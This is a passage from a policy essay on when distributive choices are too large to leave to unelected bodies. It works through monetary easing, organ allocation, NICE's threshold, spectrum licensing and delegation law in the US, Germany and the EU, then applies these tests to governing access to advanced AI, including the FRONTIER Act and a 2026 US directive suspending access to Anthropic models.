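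Both British papers measure gains relative to no easing. That comparison can show whether the Bank left pensioners worse off, but not whether it made a distributive choice, because the Bank had alternatives besides doing nothing. Mark Blyth and Eric Lonergan proposed in 2014 that central banks give money directly to households. The £375 billion of easing, divided equally, would have come to about £14,000 for each British household. The two policies aren't equivalent, since the Bank can sell its bonds again but can't recall a gift, and a much smaller gift might have stimulated the economy as much. But even a gift one-fifth that size would have given the poorest tenth about as much as the easing did.

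The Bank's two actual tools also differed in whom they helped. When Bunn, Pugh and Yeates scaled each to raise GDP by an average of 1 percent a year, rate cuts did more for the incomes of the young, at the expense of older savers, while asset purchases did more for people who owned shares. The Bank still had a little room to choose between them once rates were near zero, and no elected politician had told it how to weigh the interests of young borrowers against those of older shareholders.

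### Livers and lungs

Central banks distribute gains and losses as a side effect of their work, but the American organ transplant network deliberately decides how to distribute organs, and its choices affect who dies. About 100,000 Americans are waiting for an organ, and surgeons performed about 48,000 transplants in 2024.

Congress created the organ transplant network in 1984. Federal law requires it to distribute organs "equitably" but does not define the word. A private non-profit organisation ran the network under a government contract, and a board of mostly transplant professionals wrote the rules. For decades those rules offered most organs first to patients near the donor. This suited areas with many donors for each patient, including parts of the South and Midwest. Patients in New York had to become sicker than patients in those areas before they got a liver.

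In 1998 the federal health department issued a rule that where a patient lives should not determine who gets an organ, except where medical considerations such as avoiding wasted organs required it. Congress delayed the rule until 2000, and the network then kept most of its local boundaries for another 17 years. In November 2017 a 21-year-old New Yorker who needed lungs went to court. Within days the network replaced its local boundary for lungs with a circle extending 250 nautical miles from the donor's hospital.

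Liver patients in New York, California and Massachusetts sued the following year, and the board approved circles for livers too. Hospitals and patients in the areas that stood to lose then sued too. The new liver rule took effect in May 2019, a federal court suspended it within days, and it took effect again in February 2020.

The network also ranks liver patients by a blood-test score that predicts how soon they will die without a transplant. That ranking is as distributive as the boundaries, but it has caused far less conflict between regions. Most people accept that the sickest should come first, and doctors can check whether the score predicts deaths. The radius of a circle is also partly technical, because livers deteriorate on long flights. But medical facts don't determine how much priority a sicker patient in New York should get over one in Georgia. Elected politicians had stated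 a principle and left that trade-off to the board, and judges ended up supervising it.

### NICE and the price of a year of life

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) recommends which new medicines England's National Health Service should pay for. It measures benefit in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), where one QALY is a year of life in full health. Until 2026 its standard limit was £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY. A drug that cost £60,000 more than existing treatment and added two QALYs would have cost £30,000 per QALY, the top of that range. If it had added only 1.8 QALYs, it would have cost £33,333 per QALY, and NICE would normally not have recommended it.

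The limit exists because money spent on a new drug can't be spent on other patients. Setting it is a distributive choice, since a higher limit helps people who need new medicines and hurts people who need other care. Yet for nearly three decades, NICE rather than ministers decided which medicines the NHS paid for (Edwards, 2026, *Why raising NHS spending on new drugs by 25%*).

Trade policy changed that. On December 1, 2025, the British government announced a deal with the United States. British pharmaceutical exports would enter America tariff-free for at least three years, according to the UK government's *NHS patients and British businesses to benefit from historic changes* (2026). In return, Britain would raise NICE's range to £25,000–£35,000 and aim to double spending on new medicines from 0.3 to 0.6 percent of GDP over about a decade. Ministers did not yet have the power to impose the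 new range when they promised it, and eight days later they opened a consultation on giving themselves that power.

The Department of Health and Social Care's *Changes to NICE regulations* (2026) reports 203 responses. Three-quarters of respondents opposed dropping NICE's duty to consult on changes that followed from a minister's order. A majority also disagreed that the new power should cover only the threshold. Many wanted ministers to have no such power, while some drug companies wanted ministers to have more. The department went ahead, calling the threshold "a decision for the elected government" and leaving NICE in charge of its other methods.

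NICE did not resist the change. Its *Changes to cost effectiveness threshold next steps* (2025) describes the change as clarifying the status quo, in which ministers are responsible for the medicines budget and NICE for methodology. That description is generous, because the Department of Health and Social Care had justified the new power by pointing out that the law gave no clear mechanism for changing the threshold to support government priorities. NICE (2026) makes a better argument in its annual report, which says that in a tax-funded service, government should determine how much to spend on health, and that the thresholds express that choice. Applying the new limit took little judgement, since for drugs that had narrowly failed, NICE planned to wait for the order and then automatically add £5,000 to the highest cost per QALY its committee would accept.

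Parliament played only a small part in this case, which should be a model if elected control is what makes a distributive choice legitimate. The regulations came into force on March 24, 2026 under a procedure that needs no vote unless someone forces one. UK Parliament's *National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (Amendment) Regulations 2026 Work package* (2026) records that one committee found the explanatory material insufficient and another found that ministers had made unusual or unexpected use of their powers. Motions to stop the regulations lapsed when the session ended in April. A new motion to revoke them attracted 18 signatures (UK Parliament, 2026).

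Members of Parliament also had no official figure for what the new power would cost. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Impact assessment NICE regulations cost effectiveness threshold* gives none, on the grounds that the power has no effect until a minister uses it. This is legally correct, but it is useless for judging the stakes because ministers had already announced how they would use the power.

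Cross, Claxton and Hill, who are critics of the deal, estimate in *Health costs of the UK-US trade deal on pharmaceuticals* that the whole deal will cost the English NHS an extra £44.7 billion by the end of 2036 and cause about 229,000 excess deaths. They project the extra spending on new medicines, assume that it comes out of existing services, and multiply it by published estimates of how mortality responds to NHS spending. They also calculate that spending a similar sum on existing services would prevent 287,000 deaths. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) reports that the government disputes the excess-death calculations and says the deal takes no essential funding from frontline services.

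*Will the UK–US pharmaceuticals deal really cause 229,000 excess deaths?* objects that the estimate leaves out benefits and relies on a contested figure for what NHS money achieves elsewhere. It also objects to comparing the deal with Britain's old terms, which Britain could no longer simply keep. If the NHS budget doesn't grow to cover the deal, it is hard to avoid the critics' conclusion that the deal will cause excess deaths, but the total of 229,000 is much less certain.

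The winners are easier to identify than the losers, since nobody can name a patient who will die because a clinic had less money. By July 2026 the NHS had approved nine additional medicines, according to the UK government's *NHS patients get faster access to medicines under new pilots* (2026). The drug industry's trade body estimated that 15,000 patients a year could benefit, as Marshall reported in *15,000 patients per year could benefit from higher NICE thresholds, manufacturers say* (2026).

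Ministers did have one advantage over NICE. They could weigh patients' health against tariffs and factory jobs, a tradeoff NICE had no mandate to make, and voters could punish them for the result.

### Radio spectrum

The US Federal Communications Commission has awarded radio licences in three ways, beginning with hearings. Congress had told it to serve the "public interest", and it compared applicants by criteria it mostly invented, such as whether a station's owners would also manage it. Losing applicants could appeal, and cases dragged on for years. In 1993 a federal appeals court struck down the preference for owner-managers as arbitrary, after the commission had not shown in nearly three decades that such stations served listeners better.

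Congress authorised lotteries in 1981, and they attracted almost 400,000 applications for mobile phone licences, many from people with no intention of running a network. One group won the licence for Cape Cod in 1989 and soon sold it to a telephone company for $41 million. Although the lottery gave every applicant a fair chance at a large public asset, the public received nothing in return.

In 1993 Congress authorised the commission to auction licences, and the first auction, in 1994, raised $617 million. Congress also told the commission to create opportunities for small businesses. One of them, NextWave, bid $4.7 billion for licences, went bankrupt and fought the commission in court until 2003. Even so, losing bidders had far less to argue about than before auctions, because anyone could see who had bid most. Congress kept control of the criterion for awarding licences, letting the commission's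 power to hold auctions lapse in 2023 and restoring it in 2025.

### Six tests and where they disagree

These cases suggest six questions for deciding whether a distributive effect is too large to delegate. They are whether distribution is the purpose or a side effect, how much the decision moves, whether anyone can identify the losers, whether the losses can be undone, whether the government could compensate the losers, and whether the public has settled the criterion. In the table, "yes" counts against leaving the decision to an independent body.

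| Decision | Distribution is the purpose | Large | Losers identifiable | Hard to undo | Hard to compensate | Criterion unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British monetary easing | No | Yes, in pounds | Partly | Partly | No | No |
| Where livers go | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| NICE's threshold | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | No | Yes |
| Spectrum by hearing | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Yes |
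| Spectrum by auction | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | No |
| Early AGI access | Yes | Depends on head start | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Public compute | Yes | Depends on scale | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Financial gains | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Order of automation | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes |

**Purpose** is a poor guide to the size of a distributive effect. A test based on purpose would allow monetary easing, which moved more money than any other past case in the table, but would stop a medical board from ranking liver patients by blood tests. Purpose still matters because outsiders can judge a central bank by its inflation record, whereas a body that exists to distribute has no other result they can judge it by.

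Whether a decision has identifiable losers predicts lawsuits better than it predicts harm. A patient refused a drug at £33,000 per QALY under NICE's old limit knew exactly what she had lost. Under the new, higher limit she may get the drug, but heart and lung patients will get worse care and never connect it to the decision. A test based on identifiable losers therefore makes a higher limit look safer to delegate, even if it leads to more deaths.

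The reversibility and compensation tests fail when applied to taxation. A legislature can change a tax next year and refund whoever overpaid, so both tests would let an independent body set taxes on AGI profits. Hardly anyone accepts that, for good reason. A government can safely leave interest rates to a central bank partly because it can still tax the households that gained £350,000. If it also gave away the power to tax, no elected body could correct the results of either decision. Other decisions can pass the compensation test only while elected bodies control taxation.

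Even when a government can compensate the people who lose out, it may not do so. The British Treasury, for example, could increase the NHS budget by the cost of the deal, which would prevent most of the deaths that Cross and colleagues predict.

A settled criterion changed the outcome for spectrum. Congress had chosen the rule, but almost nothing else changed, and the same commission handed out the same kind of licence. NICE's range had also looked settled after more than two decades without change, but then ministers, before consulting the public, promised a foreign government that they would raise it.

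### Measuring size

Size remains the most natural test, but it should measure the body's freedom to choose, not the amount of money that passes through its hands. An office that posts identical cheques to every household may handle billions without making a distributive choice. The relevant amount is the most that the body could move from some groups to others by picking one permitted option over another. If two options share out the same total, that amount is

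M = ½ Σ |aᵢ − bᵢ|

where *aᵢ* and *bᵢ* are what group *i* receives under each option. The half is there because every unit that one group loses is a unit that another gains.

The three regions want the access board's 100 units of compute. If the board may divide the units freely, it can give all 100 to the richest region or all 100 to the poorest, so *M* is 100. If the statute allows only equal units or equal gains, the regions get either 33.3 units each or about 25.5, 31.9 and 42.6, so *M* is about 9. Legislators can therefore cut *M* by about 90 percent without reducing the amount of compute the board distributes.

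Someone still has to choose the threshold. President Clinton's order on regulatory analysis requires a fuller analysis of rules with an annual effect on the economy of $100 million or more. It doesn't forbid those rules, but it is evidence that a government can work with a round number. In the compute example, 9 units are worth about $28 million to the poorest region, and all 100 would be worth $300 million. The same board would therefore fall below a $100 million line under a statute that put only 9 units at stake, but well above it under one that put all 100 at stake. A small country would need a lower line, perhaps the smallest sum its legislature normally debates as a separate budget item.

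A money threshold works badly for decisions about life and death. American agencies value a statistical life at roughly $13 million when they assess regulations, so any rule that shifted eight deaths a year from one group to another would exceed a $100 million threshold. The network that allocates donor livers routinely makes decisions with effects that large. Few people would conclude that Congress should set the distances used to allocate livers, so the size of the effect can't be the only test either.

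The most defensible threshold combines three of the tests. A distributive effect is too large for an independent body to decide when the effects of its options differ by more than a figure set by the legislature, no elected body has chosen the criterion for deciding, and the losses can't readily be reversed or compensated. An independent body could still run a spectrum auction under this threshold. It could also decide on monetary easing, because the government sets the inflation target and can tax the gains. The liver boundaries exceeded the threshold while the law required only that organs be distributed "equitably". The 1998 rule should have brought them within it, but the network was slow to apply the rule.

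NICE's threshold is a difficult case. Its distributive effect was large and no elected politician had chosen the threshold, but a government could compensate for the losses by raising the NHS budget. NICE could therefore have kept control of it under the combined test, which rules out delegation only if the losses also can't be compensated. Anyone who thinks ministers were right to take it over, whatever they think of the deal, must hold that a large effect and an unsettled criterion are enough to rule out delegation. That stricter test is reasonable where governments seldom pay the compensation they could.

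### Applying the threshold to AGI

The distributive effect of early access depends largely on how long the head start lasts. In the earlier accountancy example, one firm's head start cost forty small rivals $3 million, or $75,000 each. The access board would apply the same rule everywhere, and if it produced the same result in 200 local markets, the losses would reach $600 million. An analyst who measures each application of the rule separately will never see a large effect. If losses grow evenly with time, a 14-day head start would reduce the total to about $47 million, below the American figure. But they may not, since a firm might sign its rivals' best clients in the first week.

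A long head start among safe users fails on all three counts. Its effect is large, nobody elected has chosen who gets access first, and a rival that has closed can't reopen if the board later changes its mind. Auctioning early access would solve part of this. The accountancy firm would pay up to $5 million, which is more than its rivals lose, so the legislature could use the proceeds to compensate them, though it would first have to find them. An auction would also put hospitals behind trading firms, which legislators may not want.

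Public compute is the easiest of the four to correct, because next year's shares can make up for this year's. Under the combined threshold, an independent body could divide even a large programme if it reviewed the shares every year, though the stricter version would require legislators to set the criterion first. The tests' results therefore differ most here, and the answer depends on whether losing a year matters. It may not matter much for a cancer research group, but a start-up that runs out of money in the meantime can't use next year's share.

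The legislature has to keep control of the taxes and dividends that share the financial gains, even though the combined threshold alone would let an independent body set them because they are reversible. The legislature uses them to compensate for losses from the other decisions it delegates.

The order of automation fails more clearly than early access, because the losers include people who were never hired and whom no compensation scheme could list. But a legislature could set the criterion for one narrow question at a time. For example, it might let hospitals use AI to read scans without a radiologist once the AI's error rate in trials is below the average radiologist's. A regulator that ran the trials could put many radiologists out of work, but it would still be applying a standard that elected politicians had chosen.

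## Checking what the law allows

Courts in the United States, Germany and the European Union all limit what a legislature may delegate, but none enforces the bar on delegating distributive decisions as political theorists state it. American courts mostly ask whether the statute gives the agency some guidance. German courts ask whether parliament has settled the questions that matter most for people's rights, and EU courts ask how much discretion the agency has. An access board that ranked safe users by its own judgement would probably pass the American test and fail the other two.

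### An intelligible principle

The American Constitution gives all federal legislative power to Congress. Under the nondelegation doctrine, Congress may not pass that power on, but it may let agencies fill in the details of a law. Since 1928 the Supreme Court has asked whether a statute contains an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency. Congress must make clear what general policy the agency should pursue and where its authority stops. In *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Court explained that courts and the public should also be able to tell whether the agency has followed the law. This resembles Tucker's demand for a goal that outsiders can check.

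Congress has to give more guidance when an agency's decisions affect the whole economy than when they settle a narrow technical point. But the Supreme Court has almost always found the guidance sufficient. It has struck down statutes for lacking an intelligible principle in only two cases, both in 1935. In 1943 it accepted an instruction to award radio licences in the "public interest". The communications regulator spent decades inventing its own criteria under that phrase. A statute directing the access board to serve the public interest would probably be upheld too.

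### A levy that helps some callers at others' expense

Consumers' Research concerned an openly redistributive programme. In 1996 Congress told the Federal Communications Commission to collect contributions from telecoms companies and spend them on affordable service for poor households, rural areas, schools, libraries and rural hospitals. Congress did not set a rate. Each quarter the commission divides the programme's expected costs by the companies' expected revenue, and each company pays that fraction of its own revenue. For the first quarter of 2022 the fraction was 25.2 percent, so a company expecting $10 million of covered revenue owed $2.52 million. Most companies pass the charge on to their customers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025).

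Consumers' Research, a non-profit organisation, argued that the contributions were taxes and that Congress must set a rate or a cap for any tax an agency collects. It also objected that a private company prepares the projections used to set the levy, which take effect unless the commission acts within 14 days. A federal appeals court struck the scheme down because it combined these two features. In June 2025 the Supreme Court reversed that decision by six votes to three.

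Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the majority that no special rule applies to taxes. The statute told the commission to raise a "sufficient" sum, which she read as both a minimum and a maximum. It also named the beneficiaries and limited the subsidies to services that are essential, affordable and already in wide use. She thought requiring a cap would protect nobody, because Congress could comply by letting the commission collect any amount up to $5 trillion. The commission moves billions of dollars, but Congress had already decided who should benefit. Her reasoning fits the idea that a distributive choice is large when the body making it has a lot of freedom, however much money it handles.

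Justice Neil Gorsuch, dissenting with Justices Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito, replied that the Court had never let an agency impose a domestic tax without a rate or a cap. He thought "universal service" had no settled meaning, which left the commission free to decide how much to collect. He also argued that the levy was a tax partly because it took money from some and gave it to others. The majority answered in a footnote that federal deposit insurance does the same when it charges banks and pays the depositors of failed ones. The six justices in the majority gave redistribution no legal weight, and the dissenters used it only to help identify the levy as a tax. A rate or cap in the statute might have satisfied the dissenters.

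Justice Brett Kavanaugh came closer to the distributive bar. He joined the majority, but wrote separately that delegations to independent agencies are more likely to be unconstitutional than delegations to the President or to agencies the President controls. A year later, in Trump v. Slaughter (June 2026), the Court ended the protections against dismissal that Congress had given to agency officials. That makes the access board hard to build in the United States. Congress could give its members fixed terms, but a President who could dismiss them would have a way to steer them.

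### Clear words for big powers

Under the major questions doctrine, courts will not read vague words in a statute as granting a power of vast economic or political significance. Congress can grant such a power, but it has to do so clearly.

In the latest test, *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), the Supreme Court held that a law letting presidents regulate imports in an emergency did not authorise President Trump's tariffs. The six justices in the majority disagreed about why. Chief Justice John Roberts relied partly on the major questions doctrine, but only Gorsuch and Justice Amy Coney Barrett joined him on that point (The Regulatory Review, *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine*, 2026). Kagan and two others thought the ordinary meaning of the text was enough. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, counts four opinions that embrace the doctrine in different ways,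 so its exact reach is still unclear.

Roberts also rejected the argument that emergencies and foreign affairs fall outside the doctrine. According to SCOTUSblog's *Supreme Court strikes down tariffs* (2026), he suggested that courts should be skeptical when a president cites an emergency to take powers that belong to Congress. A government that used an old emergency or export-control law to decide which firms get a new AI system would have to overcome that skepticism.

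An elected president lost the tariff case, so the doctrine protects Congress's powers from elected and unelected officials alike, while the distributive bar applies only to unelected ones. The doctrine is also easy to satisfy in a new law. Congress could write that the access board "may decide who uses a new system during its first 180 days", which would make clear to judges that it meant to grant that power.

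### Places in German medical schools

German law comes closest to barring delegation on distributive grounds. The Federal Constitutional Court holds that parliament must decide essential matters itself, especially those that affect how people can exercise their basic rights. The constitution also requires any statute that lets ministers issue regulations to state the regulations' content, purpose and extent.

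The Court applied this rule to a scarce good in 1972. Hamburg's law let the university restrict admissions but did not say how to choose among qualified applicants when there were too few places to study medicine. The judges reasoned that nobody can become a doctor without a place, and that the state ran nearly all the medical schools, so whoever picked the students was allotting chances in life. They held that the legislature had to decide at least what kinds of criteria would count and how they ranked, while the university could work out the details. Bavaria had set a criterion that favored local applicants, but the Court struck it down as unequal treatment.

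By the winter of 2017, about 43,000 people were applying for about 9,200 places. In the main procedure, school grades decided 20 percent of the places and waiting time another 20 percent. Universities awarded the rest by their own procedures. In December 2017 the Court found parts of this system unconstitutional. Legislators had to list the criteria, and universities could no longer add their own. Universities could still test applicants' aptitude, but only in a standardised way that left little room for an interviewer's preferences. The German states then agreed on new rules, which their parliaments approved. Grades now decide 30 percent of those places, and measures of aptitude other than grades decide 10 percent. Universities fill the remaining 60 percent using criteria on the legislators' list.

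An access board that chose among safe applicants would do much the same job as those universities. Under the German rule, parliament would have to tell the board, for example, that expected lives saved come first and the applicant's size second. The board could then decide how to measure each. An instruction to give access "where it does most good" would not be enough.

The comparison has limits. A law firm that gets a system 180 days late can still practise law, while a rejected applicant cannot practise medicine. The state also ran the medical schools, whereas private companies build AI systems. Both differences would shrink if AGI became necessary to practise a profession and a public board controlled every release.

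The rule may apply less readily to public compute, because German courts generally let the government grant subsidies under an approved budget, without a statute that sets the criteria. Restrictions therefore get closer legal scrutiny than subsidies. Somebody worried about distribution would want subsidies scrutinised at least as closely, since a large compute programme could determine which start-ups survive.

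The Court gives parliament more room to delegate decisions about technical safety. In 1978 it reviewed the law under which officials licensed a fast-breeder nuclear reactor at Kalkar. The law required whatever precautions were necessary given the state of science and technology, and left officials to decide what those were. The judges accepted this because parliament had made the basic decision to allow nuclear power, and a fixed list of precautions would soon have been out of date. The German parliament could probably delegate AGI safety testing in similar terms, but it would itself have to choose the criteria for dividing scarce access.

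In a 2019 ruling on European banking supervision, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court held that independent agencies weaken the link between voters and public power. Their independence therefore needs a specific justification, and the weaker link must be partly offset by measures such as duties to report to parliament. These requirements apply to all independent bodies, whether or not they redistribute anything.

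### The Meroni limit

The European Union's limit on delegation comes from a dispute over scrap metal. In the 1950s, steelmakers paid a levy on the scrap they bought, which subsidised imported scrap to even out their costs. The High Authority, the forerunner of the European Commission, let two private bodies in Brussels run the scheme. Meroni, an Italian steelmaker, challenged its bill for the levy, and the European Court of Justice annulled the bill in 1958.

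The judges held that an institution may delegate clearly defined executive powers if a court can check their use against objective criteria. It may not delegate discretion so wide that it amounts to making economic policy, because the new body's choices would then replace those of the institution the treaty made responsible.

The scrap scheme closely resembled the American telephone levy. In both, a private body helped calculate a charge that moved money between companies in the same industry. The High Authority had kept the right to refuse to approve the bodies' decisions, but the European judges thought this gave it too little control. The American judges accepted a system in which the commission can approve the figures by staying silent, because it sets the rules for the projections and can revise them.

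The European Court loosened the limit in 2014. An EU regulation let the European Securities and Markets Authority ban short selling, which means selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back more cheaply. Britain argued that deciding when to do so involved the kind of discretion that Meroni forbade. The Court disagreed, because the authority could act only if markets or financial stability were under threat across borders and national regulators had not dealt with the threat. It also had to consult other bodies first, and its bans lapsed after three months unless it renewed them. The Court also noted that the authority was a public body set up by the EU's legislators, unlike the private Brussels bodies in Meroni.

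The authority's bans could cost traders a great deal of money, but the judges based their decision on the conditions attached to its power rather than the size of the losses. A European access board that could suspend a dangerous system for three months, on listed grounds, would closely resemble the securities authority. But a board deciding whether hospitals or drug companies get access would have no such list to follow.

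The Court still applies this limit. In 2024 it ruled on the forced sale of a failing Spanish bank, Banco Popular, to a rival under a plan that an EU agency had drawn up and the Commission had endorsed. It held that the Commission's endorsement gave the plan its legal effect, partly because Meroni requires an institution to take responsibility for discretionary choices. A drafter could therefore satisfy Meroni by giving the access board's powers to the Commission, but voters don't elect the Commission directly either, so the public would have no more direct control than before.

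### Weighing the effects of bond purchases

In 2020 the German Constitutional Court ruled on a programme of government bond purchases that the independent European Central Bank (ECB) had begun in 2015. The European Court of Justice had upheld the programme in 2018, but the German judges refused to follow that ruling. They held that the ECB had not shown that it had weighed the programme's monetary benefits against its economic effects, including those on savers, pensions, house prices and companies that would otherwise have failed. The Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, would have to stop taking part after three months unless the ECB supplied that assessment.

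The bank released documents showing its reasoning, and the German parliament accepted them in July 2020. The following year the Constitutional Court rejected applications to enforce the ruling further.

The distributive bar would take the choice between savers and borrowers away from unelected officials, whereas the German Court left it with them and told them to make it more carefully. That could make the problem worse, because a central bank that must decide how much harm to savers is acceptable has more discretion than one that only pursues its inflation target. Requiring officials to publish the effects instead would avoid this. The access board could estimate who gains and loses from each release, as a central bank can for a rate cut, and leave elected politicians to decide whether those gains and losses are acceptable.

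### Checking the access board

The table shows the likely result for five powers that a legislature might write into the board's statute, assuming the board is set up as an EU agency. It does not cover whether the board's members could keep their independence.

| Power in the statute | United States | Germany | EU agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block systems that fail a defined safety test | Lawful | Lawful | Lawful with precise conditions |
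| Rank safe users "where it does most good" | Probably lawful | Probably unlawful | Probably unlawful |
| Divide public compute by a statutory formula | Lawful | Lawful | Lawful |
| Divide public compute as the board sees fit | Probably lawful | Uncertain | Doubtful |
| Set the rate of a tax on AI profits | Possible with a guiding principle | Unlawful | Unlawful |

As the last row shows, American law is far from Tucker's criteria, since the Supreme Court would ask only whether Congress had given the board enough guidance. German parliaments must set the essential elements of a tax by statute, and the EU's treaties leave tax laws to member states' governments acting unanimously.

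### Whose benefits count in the FRONTIER Act

A real bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), raises the same questions. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on July 23, 2026. It would cover developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and would require the largest of them to reduce risk enough that "the anticipated benefits of a frontier model" will "outweigh its level of catastrophic risk". Whoever applies this standard would have to consider how likely and how large the benefits and risks are.

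The bill defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable danger that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of a few listed causes, such as help with a biological weapon. A fall in share prices does not count as property damage, and lost jobs or clients do not count as catastrophic risks.

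The bill does not define the benefits, which could include cures for patients, lower prices for customers or profits for the developer's shareholders. It also sets no limit on risk, so it may allow a more dangerous model if the benefits are larger.

The bill's definition allows the same model to pass or fail, depending on whether dollars are weighted by income. In an invented example, a model brings $200 million a year to people in a region where the average income is $80,000. It also has a 5 percent chance each year of causing $2 billion of damage in a region where the average income is $20,000, for an expected loss of $100 million. If every dollar counts the same, the model passes because its benefits are twice the expected loss. With distributional weights, it fails once the elasticity exceeds 0.5, because a dollar in the poorer region then counts more than twice as much as one in the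 richer region. At the value of 1.4 that the American government briefly recommended, the benefits are worth only about $29 million on the poorer region's scale.

Private organisations would apply this standard first. A developer with more than $5 billion of revenue and at least $10 billion of AI development spending over three years would have to hire a licensed verifier, independent of the AI industry, to assess it at least every six months. Each verifier would propose its own benchmarks and methods when applying for a licence, so verifiers might count benefits differently. A developer could then hire the one whose method suited it.

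A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would be in charge, writing the rules for assessments, licensing verifiers after finding their methods adequate to meet the standard, and revoking a verifier's licence when models it had verified fell short. The Under Secretary could prevent shopping around among verifiers by telling them all which benefits to count, but would then be making the distributive choice that Congress had left open.

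The Commerce Secretary, a member of the President's cabinet, would appoint the Under Secretary, whose office would be part of the Commerce Department. So the office isn't an independent body, and the distributive bar does not strictly apply to it. Voters could punish a president for the office's decisions. But this accountability to voters is weak when a private verifier has made the first judgement and an official few people have heard of has approved the verifier's method.

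The Secretary would hold the strongest power personally. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the Secretary could suspend or restrict a model after finding that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, and the Secretary could renew a final order only with a new finding. These limits resemble those on Europe's short-selling bans. The bill also gives developers a hearing and lets them go to court. An order would determine whether anyone may use a model, but the bill gives the Secretary no power to choose which safe users get it first.

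An American court would probably uphold the benefits clause, because it states a general policy and the definitions of catastrophic risk and covered developers set boundaries. The verifiers might face a separate challenge, because Congress cannot let private parties govern others. In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let a majority of coal producers set wages and hours for the whole industry, but it later upheld a scheme in which producers advised a public commission that had the final say. The FRONTIER Act is closer to the later scheme, as long as the Under Secretary actually supervises the verifiers.

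The major questions doctrine would matter more if an official read the bill too broadly. An Under Secretary who refused to license any verifier that passed models likely to replace accountants would be claiming a power over employment that the bill does not grant. The clause would be harder to defend in Germany, because engineers can investigate "the state of science and technology" but not whether shareholders' profits should offset a danger to other people's town. The same clause might give an EU agency more discretion than Meroni allows.

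The bill has not become law, and its text is changing. The House referred it to two committees the day it was introduced, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). On November 19 Trahan released a summary of a revised version that would let states keep stricter laws. The full text had not appeared ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) cite a Politico report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not signed on to the changes. Democrats take control of the House in January, when bills from the old Congress lapse and sponsors have to reintroduce them, which gives the drafters a chance to specify whose benefits count.

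### Lawful and legitimate

The FRONTIER Act's benefits clause could survive every American legal challenge and still leave officials a choice that Tucker and Majone would reserve for elected politicians. The Supreme Court's tolerance of such delegation doesn't show that Tucker and Majone are wrong. In a 2001 case about air pollution, the Court said it had almost never felt qualified to second-guess Congress about how much judgement to leave to those who apply a law. Judges have reason to hold back, since they are unelected too and have no precise measure of how much discretion is excessive, but that doesn't justify the same restraint from members of Congress, who can write the missing criterion themselves.

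Parliament can follow the German rule and still choose badly. A statute that gave banks early access before hospitals would satisfy the rule, because parliament itself would have set the criterion. Judges might strike it down for treating applicants unequally, but if it survived, the patients who waited would be no better off than if an unelected body had made the same choice.

The law may also forbid arrangements that Tucker would favor. Tucker would want a safety tester whom a president could not dismiss for blocking a popular system just before an election. After the Court's 2026 ruling on dismissals, Congress may be unable to create such a position, even if the tester would apply a precise standard, have broad public support and have no distributive choices left to make.

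## Who decides if the independent body may not

If a legislature refuses to create the access board, someone still has to choose who gets a new system first, and the refusal does not give that choice to voters. In the United States in 2026, a company, Anthropic, made the choice at first, and then officials who work for an elected president made it. Congress could have decided but passed no law on it. This example covers only a few months of one unusual administration, but it shows how the alternatives to an independent body can work in practice.

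### Anthropic chooses its partners

Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* recounts that Anthropic, like Google with Argon later in the year, gave the model first to selected partners so that they could strengthen their defences. Anthropic called the programme Project Glasswing. On June 2 Anthropic extended it to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries, according to a copy of the company's home page that Robelk1 posted in *Fable 5 is nothing besides expensive loops*.

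*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI often included major business customers in such programmes. A company that picks defenders from among its customers may be choosing well, since a large bank has a lot to protect, or it may be rewarding a good client. Outsiders can't tell which, because no law required Anthropic to explain why one bank got Mythos and another didn't.

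On June 9 Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public, with safeguards meant to stop people using it to hack infrastructure. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) points out that less than three months earlier, the company had thought no existing safeguards were good enough. Anthropic gave a small number of Glasswing partners Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards.

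### The June order

President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409 a week before that release. The order lets developers show the government a powerful model for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners" (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). The director of the National Security Agency uses a classified benchmark to decide which models are powerful enough to count. Developers may also work with the government to select the trusted partners.

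The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing and creates no right anyone can enforce against the government. A hospital that failed to get onto the list of trusted partners could not sue under the order.

One clause comes close to a distributive criterion. It directs the Department of Homeland Security to help operators of critical infrastructure get cybersecurity tools, including the covered models "where appropriate", and gives rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as examples. These users would probably be outbid if access were auctioned. An elected president had therefore given some guidance on who should benefit, though officials would still decide how many rural hospitals got a model and when.

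### Nineteen days without Fable

On June 12, three days after the release, the US government directed Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the directive gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everybody. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the directive, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

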